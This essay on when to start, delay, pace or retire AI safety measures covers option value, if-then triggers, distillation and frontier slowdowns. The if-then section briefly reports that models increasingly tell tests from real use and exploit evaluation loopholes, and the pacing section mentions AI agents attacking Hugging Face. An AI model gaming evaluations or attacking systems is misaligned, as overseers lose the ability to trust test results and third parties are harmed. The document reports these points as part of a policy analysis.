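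Published lags also measure the past, while the rule requires a forecast. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes how long ago the leader had the follower's present ability from how long the follower will need to reach the leader's. Suppose the leader is 8 points ahead on some index and gains 16 points a year, while the follower gains 12. The published lag would be six months, but the follower would need eight months to reach the leader's present score. If the follower were improving faster than the leader, it would reach that score sooner than the published lag suggests, and the real deadline would be earlier.

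Nobody knows in advance when an AI capability will first appear, so a measure may start too early or too late. The best start date depends on how much damage each mistake does. If each month of starting too late does nine times as much damage as each month of starting too early, the best date is the one with a 10% chance of being too late, compared with 50% if the two do equal damage. A hospital's emergency plan, which does little harm if it starts early, should therefore start much sooner than a restriction that burdens millions of honest users.

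Missing the deadline is also worse for some measures than for others. An audit that uncovers a dangerous ability a month after the developer published the weights can't undo the release. A stockpile of respirators that arrives six months late leaves people exposed for six months, but protects them from then on. A government that has missed the deadline for a restriction should usually turn to defences, because these still help when they arrive late.

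### The case for acting early and the case for waiting

The British scholar David Collingridge described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society can change its course easily but doesn't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. This is now called the Collingridge dilemma.

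Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for AI. Acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Open-weight models make waiting riskier than it was for most of the technologies Collingridge discussed, because a government can lose control of a model on the day of its release, long before anyone depends on it.

The main reasons to act early are that nobody can recall published weights and that limits become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper. Political institutions also move slowly, as Amodei notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Late measures tend to be crude. The US directive of June 2026 cut off every user of two Anthropic models because the company could not check nationality in time. mtslive's *America First* argues for building the tools to slow AI before anyone needs them, partly because rushed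 rules could concentrate the market in a few companies.

One reason to wait is that the evidence is weak. The laboratory trial of novices could neither establish nor rule out a moderate benefit from AI, so a government that acted on it might burden biologists without any benefit. Early rules can also address the wrong risk. During the staged release of GPT-2, OpenAI feared automated disinformation and spam but found no strong evidence of misuse. Restrictions also delay medicines, repairs and ordinary work that people would have done with the model.

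Some measures can't start early because they require models that don't exist yet. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He compares studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a good objection to an early pause for research, but it doesn't apply to patching hospital software or buying respirators, which can begin before dangerous models exist.

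Collingridge advised favoring decisions that are easy to correct. OpenAI lost little by delaying the release of GPT-2, because it could still publish the model later, and did. A permanent licensing system with its own agency and industry of consultants would be much harder to abandon if it turned out to be useless. A legislature can limit the harm from an early mistake by setting a date on which the law expires unless renewed.

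### How much a delay is worth

An example shows why being able to reverse a decision matters so much. Suppose a model would give honest users $20 million of benefits a month for a year, until a better model replaces it. There is a 10% chance that it has a dangerous ability, in which case releasing it would do $1 billion of net harm, spread evenly over the year. Three months of testing would show whether it has that ability.

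| Decision | If the model is safe (90%) | If it is dangerous (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | +$240 million | −$1,000 million | +$116 million |
| Test for three months, then publish if safe | +$180 million | 0 | +$162 million |
| Release it as a closed model now, and withdraw it after three months if dangerous | +$240 million | −$250 million | +$191 million |

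Waiting is worth $46 million more than publishing immediately, because the developer can still choose not to publish. Economists call this gain option value. Publishing immediately would still pass a simple cost-benefit test, because its expected value is positive. The closed release does best because the developer can withdraw the model when the results arrive, although the example ignores any benefits that only open weights provide.

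Waiting for a test result is worthwhile only if the test prevents more expected harm than the delay loses in expected benefits. Each month of waiting loses $18 million of expected benefits (90% of $20 million), and a perfect test prevents $100 million of expected harm, so the developer should wait if the test takes less than about five and a half months. A test that catches only half of dangerous models prevents $50 million of expected harm, which doesn't justify even a three-month delay. If a rival has already published a model that lets attackers do 90% of the same harm, even a perfect test prevents only $10 million, which justifies a delay of about two weeks.

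The case for delay is much stronger when the possible harm is a pandemic. A 0.1% chance of $1 trillion in harm is an expected loss of $1 billion, far more than the model's benefits over its whole useful life. A developer might still publish because other people would bear most of the harm, so the decision can't be left to developers alone.

Waiting is valuable because of what people learn or prepare in the meantime. A developer that withholds a model for three months without testing it has only lost three months of benefits.

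### If-then rules

An if-then rule commits a company or government in advance to taking a specified measure if a model passes a specified test. This avoids burdening anyone before there is evidence, and means the response is already decided when the evidence arrives. According to Bengio and colleagues, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025 describing how they will manage risks as their models improve. Most such commitments are voluntary, though a few jurisdictions are turning some of them into law.

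The trigger has to allow for the measure's lead time. Suppose the concern is a network attack that takes a human expert 20 hours, and the measure must start 12 months before a closed model can complete such an attack half the time. At the doubling time of 5.7 months that Lyptus Research measured, the length of task that models can complete grows over 12 months by a factor of 2^(12/5.7), or about 4.3. The trigger should therefore be a closed model completing, half the time, a task that takes an expert just under five hours. If the trigger were the 20-hour attack itself, the measure would start a year late.

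Tests can also miss a capability. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A safety margin in the trigger helps, as does letting outsiders see how a company trains and tests its models. Companies may also follow only the letter of such rules. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that anyone could write a risk-report requirement that a determined company couldn't game. He notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's law and has a separate policy of its own.

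A rival can make the trigger useless. Suppose a developer promises not to publish any model that passes a hacking test, and a rival then publishes one that does. If the developer keeps its promise, it loses customers and protects almost nobody.

Some developers have anticipated this in their policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to remain more protective than the other developer. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 had a similar clause, under which the company would also acknowledge the overall risk and make the case for regulation to the US government.

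Such clauses are reasonable for one company, because a safeguard that attackers can avoid does little good. But if every developer has such a clause, the least careful developer sets the standard for all of them. The developer that wants to relax its rules also decides whether the conditions are met, so an outside evaluator should make that judgement instead.

Governments can avoid part of the problem by using two triggers, which let them adjust their response rather than abandon it when a rival releases a model. When the first closed model passes the test, they start the defences and require checks before anyone in their jurisdiction publishes a model with the same ability. When an open-weight model passes, whoever made it, they drop the checks for that ability and speed up the defences.

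### Whether slowing the frontier helps

Slowing frontier development delays capabilities that no model has yet. It doesn't affect models that are already public, and developers behind the frontier can keep trying to match existing closed models. How much it delays the spread of new capabilities depends on how much those developers rely on the leaders.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind the Americans, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow so closely. The longer figure draws on work by the think tank IFP, which estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which should put them about 13 months ahead, and that distillation closes about half of that gap. In Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*,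 Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft similarly estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation.

As a rough calculation from these figures, suppose a closed American model would normally gain some capability in January 2028. Followers who can copy it would publish an equal model seven months later, in August 2028. Working alone, they would reach the same capability in February 2029, 13 months after the original date.

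| American slowdown | First closed American model | First open-weight model | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | January 2028 | August 2028 | 7 months |
| 6 months | July 2028 | February 2029 | 7 months |
| 12 months | January 2029 | February 2029 | 1 month |
| 18 months | July 2029 | February 2029 | The open-weight model comes first |

The first six months of slowdown delay the spread by six months, but slowing down for longer does not by itself delay it further. A longer slowdown also removes the warning that a closed model provides, because the capability may appear first in a model that anyone can download.

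In ChinaTalk's other scenario, American developers build the model on schedule but release it later. The open-weight dates would stay the same if followers could not copy the model before its release. But vetted defenders could use it from January 2028, so a 12-month delay would give them a head start of 13 months instead of one. Holding back a finished model is therefore better for preparing defences, although building it later is better for avoiding the danger that developers lose control of it during testing.

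The February 2029 date is uncertain. Followers could get there sooner if they obtained more chips. They could also take longer if the frontier slowed, since they learn from leaders through more than distillation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* suggests that followers try harder to copy a result once a leader has shown it is possible. For example, a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release. If the frontier slowed, leaders would show followers fewer new results that are possible.

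Some Chinese developers themselves worry about this dependence. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned his AI laboratory from distilling other companies' models, reportedly in part because copying Claude could help ByteDance catch up with it but was unlikely to help ByteDance overtake it. mtslive suggests that, because of this dependence, an American slowdown alone might slow everyone, but calls this speculation and proposes measuring how much each foreign release depends on American models.

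Blocking distillation would slow the followers whatever the leaders do. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences, such as hiding its models' full reasoning, have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. ChinaTalk points out that a model that writes software still has to show the user its code and many of its actions. A follower can learn from both without seeing the reasoning, because it can check the code by running it. Hiding the reasoning may therefore work least well for programming, the skill closest to building exploits.

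### Pacing and halting

Amodei proposed in September 2026 that developers slow down. His two reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. He set out three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes such coordination difficult.
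3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

He believes that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it to make AI systems behave as intended. Slowing the few leading developers suits this goal, which mainly concerns frontier models. The plan would do less to protect against people who misuse AI. It can't affect GLM-5.3, and based on the figures above, the first two steps alone would delay new open-weight capabilities by about half a year.

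The size of the American lead also limits the plan, as Amodei acknowledges. ChinaTalk estimates a lead of only 13 or 14 months even if China is unable to follow closely, so a two-year slowdown would need Chinese cooperation or a much larger lead. Amodei wants to enlarge the lead with stricter controls on chips and distillation. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* warns that Beijing could retaliate by restricting rare earths.

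Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, objects that nobody says how large a lead would be enough. When she asked people in Washington, none had a clear answer, and the implicit answer seemed to be "the larger, the better". If so, no lead will ever be large enough for the United States to slow down. It can avoid this by setting a threshold in advance. For example, it could commit to lengthening its pre-release tests by three months once its measured lead exceeds nine months.

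Other critics think the fear of China is exaggerated. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argued in November 2025 that America's tenfold advantage in compute gave it a lead of one or two years, and that safety rules were too small a burden to change the outcome. The argument is persuasive for rules such as audits, but a deliberate slowdown of a year would be a far larger burden. Neither government has been receptive to slowing down. Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026) reports that President Trump opposes it because "whoever wins AI wins". According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese development.

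*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added principles for legislation in November, including independent audits and a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. Zvi supports most of them but thinks the tests and audits lack force. He also says that companies, wanting to protect their intellectual property, have not given evaluators the full access they promised.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers superhuman AI a threat to human survival, wants to go much further. In November 2025, its researchers proposed an international agreement, led by the United States and China, to prevent anyone from building such AI until it is safe. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, track AI chips to verify compliance, and prohibit research that makes dangerous AI easier to build. People could keep using current AI applications.

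The research ban is essential to the plan. If a capability needs 10²⁶ operations today and better methods reduce this by a factor of six a year, a developer could reach it within the limit in about 2.6 years. If the ban slowed the reduction to a factor of two a year, reaching it would take about 6.6 years. The agreement would stop more capable open-weight models from appearing while defenders caught up, but it would not remove the ones people already have. If governments could enforce it, the agreement would give defenders more time than any other proposal.

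That condition is the main difficulty, and MIRI says the political will doesn't exist yet. Verifying a ban on research would also be far more intrusive than counting chips. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because AI has great benefits, and because he believes companies can build it safely. Zvi replies that the first objection seems to be about a one-sided pause, and asks Amodei to say whether he would support one that included everybody. MIRI's proposal includes China, so an opponent must rely on the other objections or show that China would cheat without being caught.

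None of these plans could start quickly. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's view that companies should set voluntary standards in the meantime because laws take time. Under the lead-time rule, work on an agreement that takes three years to negotiate and verify has to begin about two and a half years before the capability it is meant to prevent.

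### When to retire or redirect a measure

A restriction on a fixed capability should end once the attackers it was meant to stop can get the same capability elsewhere. An open-weight model with the same name for an ability isn't enough. It has to perform the task about as reliably, on hardware those attackers can afford. Some measures also have a second purpose that outlasts the first:

| Measure | What happens once an open-weight model has the capability | Sensible response |
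|---|---|---|
| A closed model's refusal to help with the task | Skilled attackers switch models, while honest users still meet refusals | Retire it, starting with verified defenders |
| Testing models for the capability before release | A further release adds little | Redirect the tests to the next dangerous ability |
| Chip export controls | They can't stop anyone from running the public model | Keep them only if they still serve a frontier target |
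| Screening of DNA orders | The attacker still needs the physical material | Keep and strengthen it |
| Patching and incident response | More people can attack | Expand them |

Authorities should write the conditions for ending a measure into it when they adopt it. Once it is in place, the officials who run it and the companies that sell compliance services will have reasons to keep it, and politicians will fear being blamed if an attack follows its repeal. A rule could require a review within 30 days of any open-weight model passing the relevant test, and expire unless the regulator shows what it still prevents.

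A regulator should keep the staff who enforced a restriction after it ends. If it has spent 18 months hiring testers and negotiating access to models, starting over would take much of that time again. If it kept its staff and legal powers, it could turn to a new capability in weeks.
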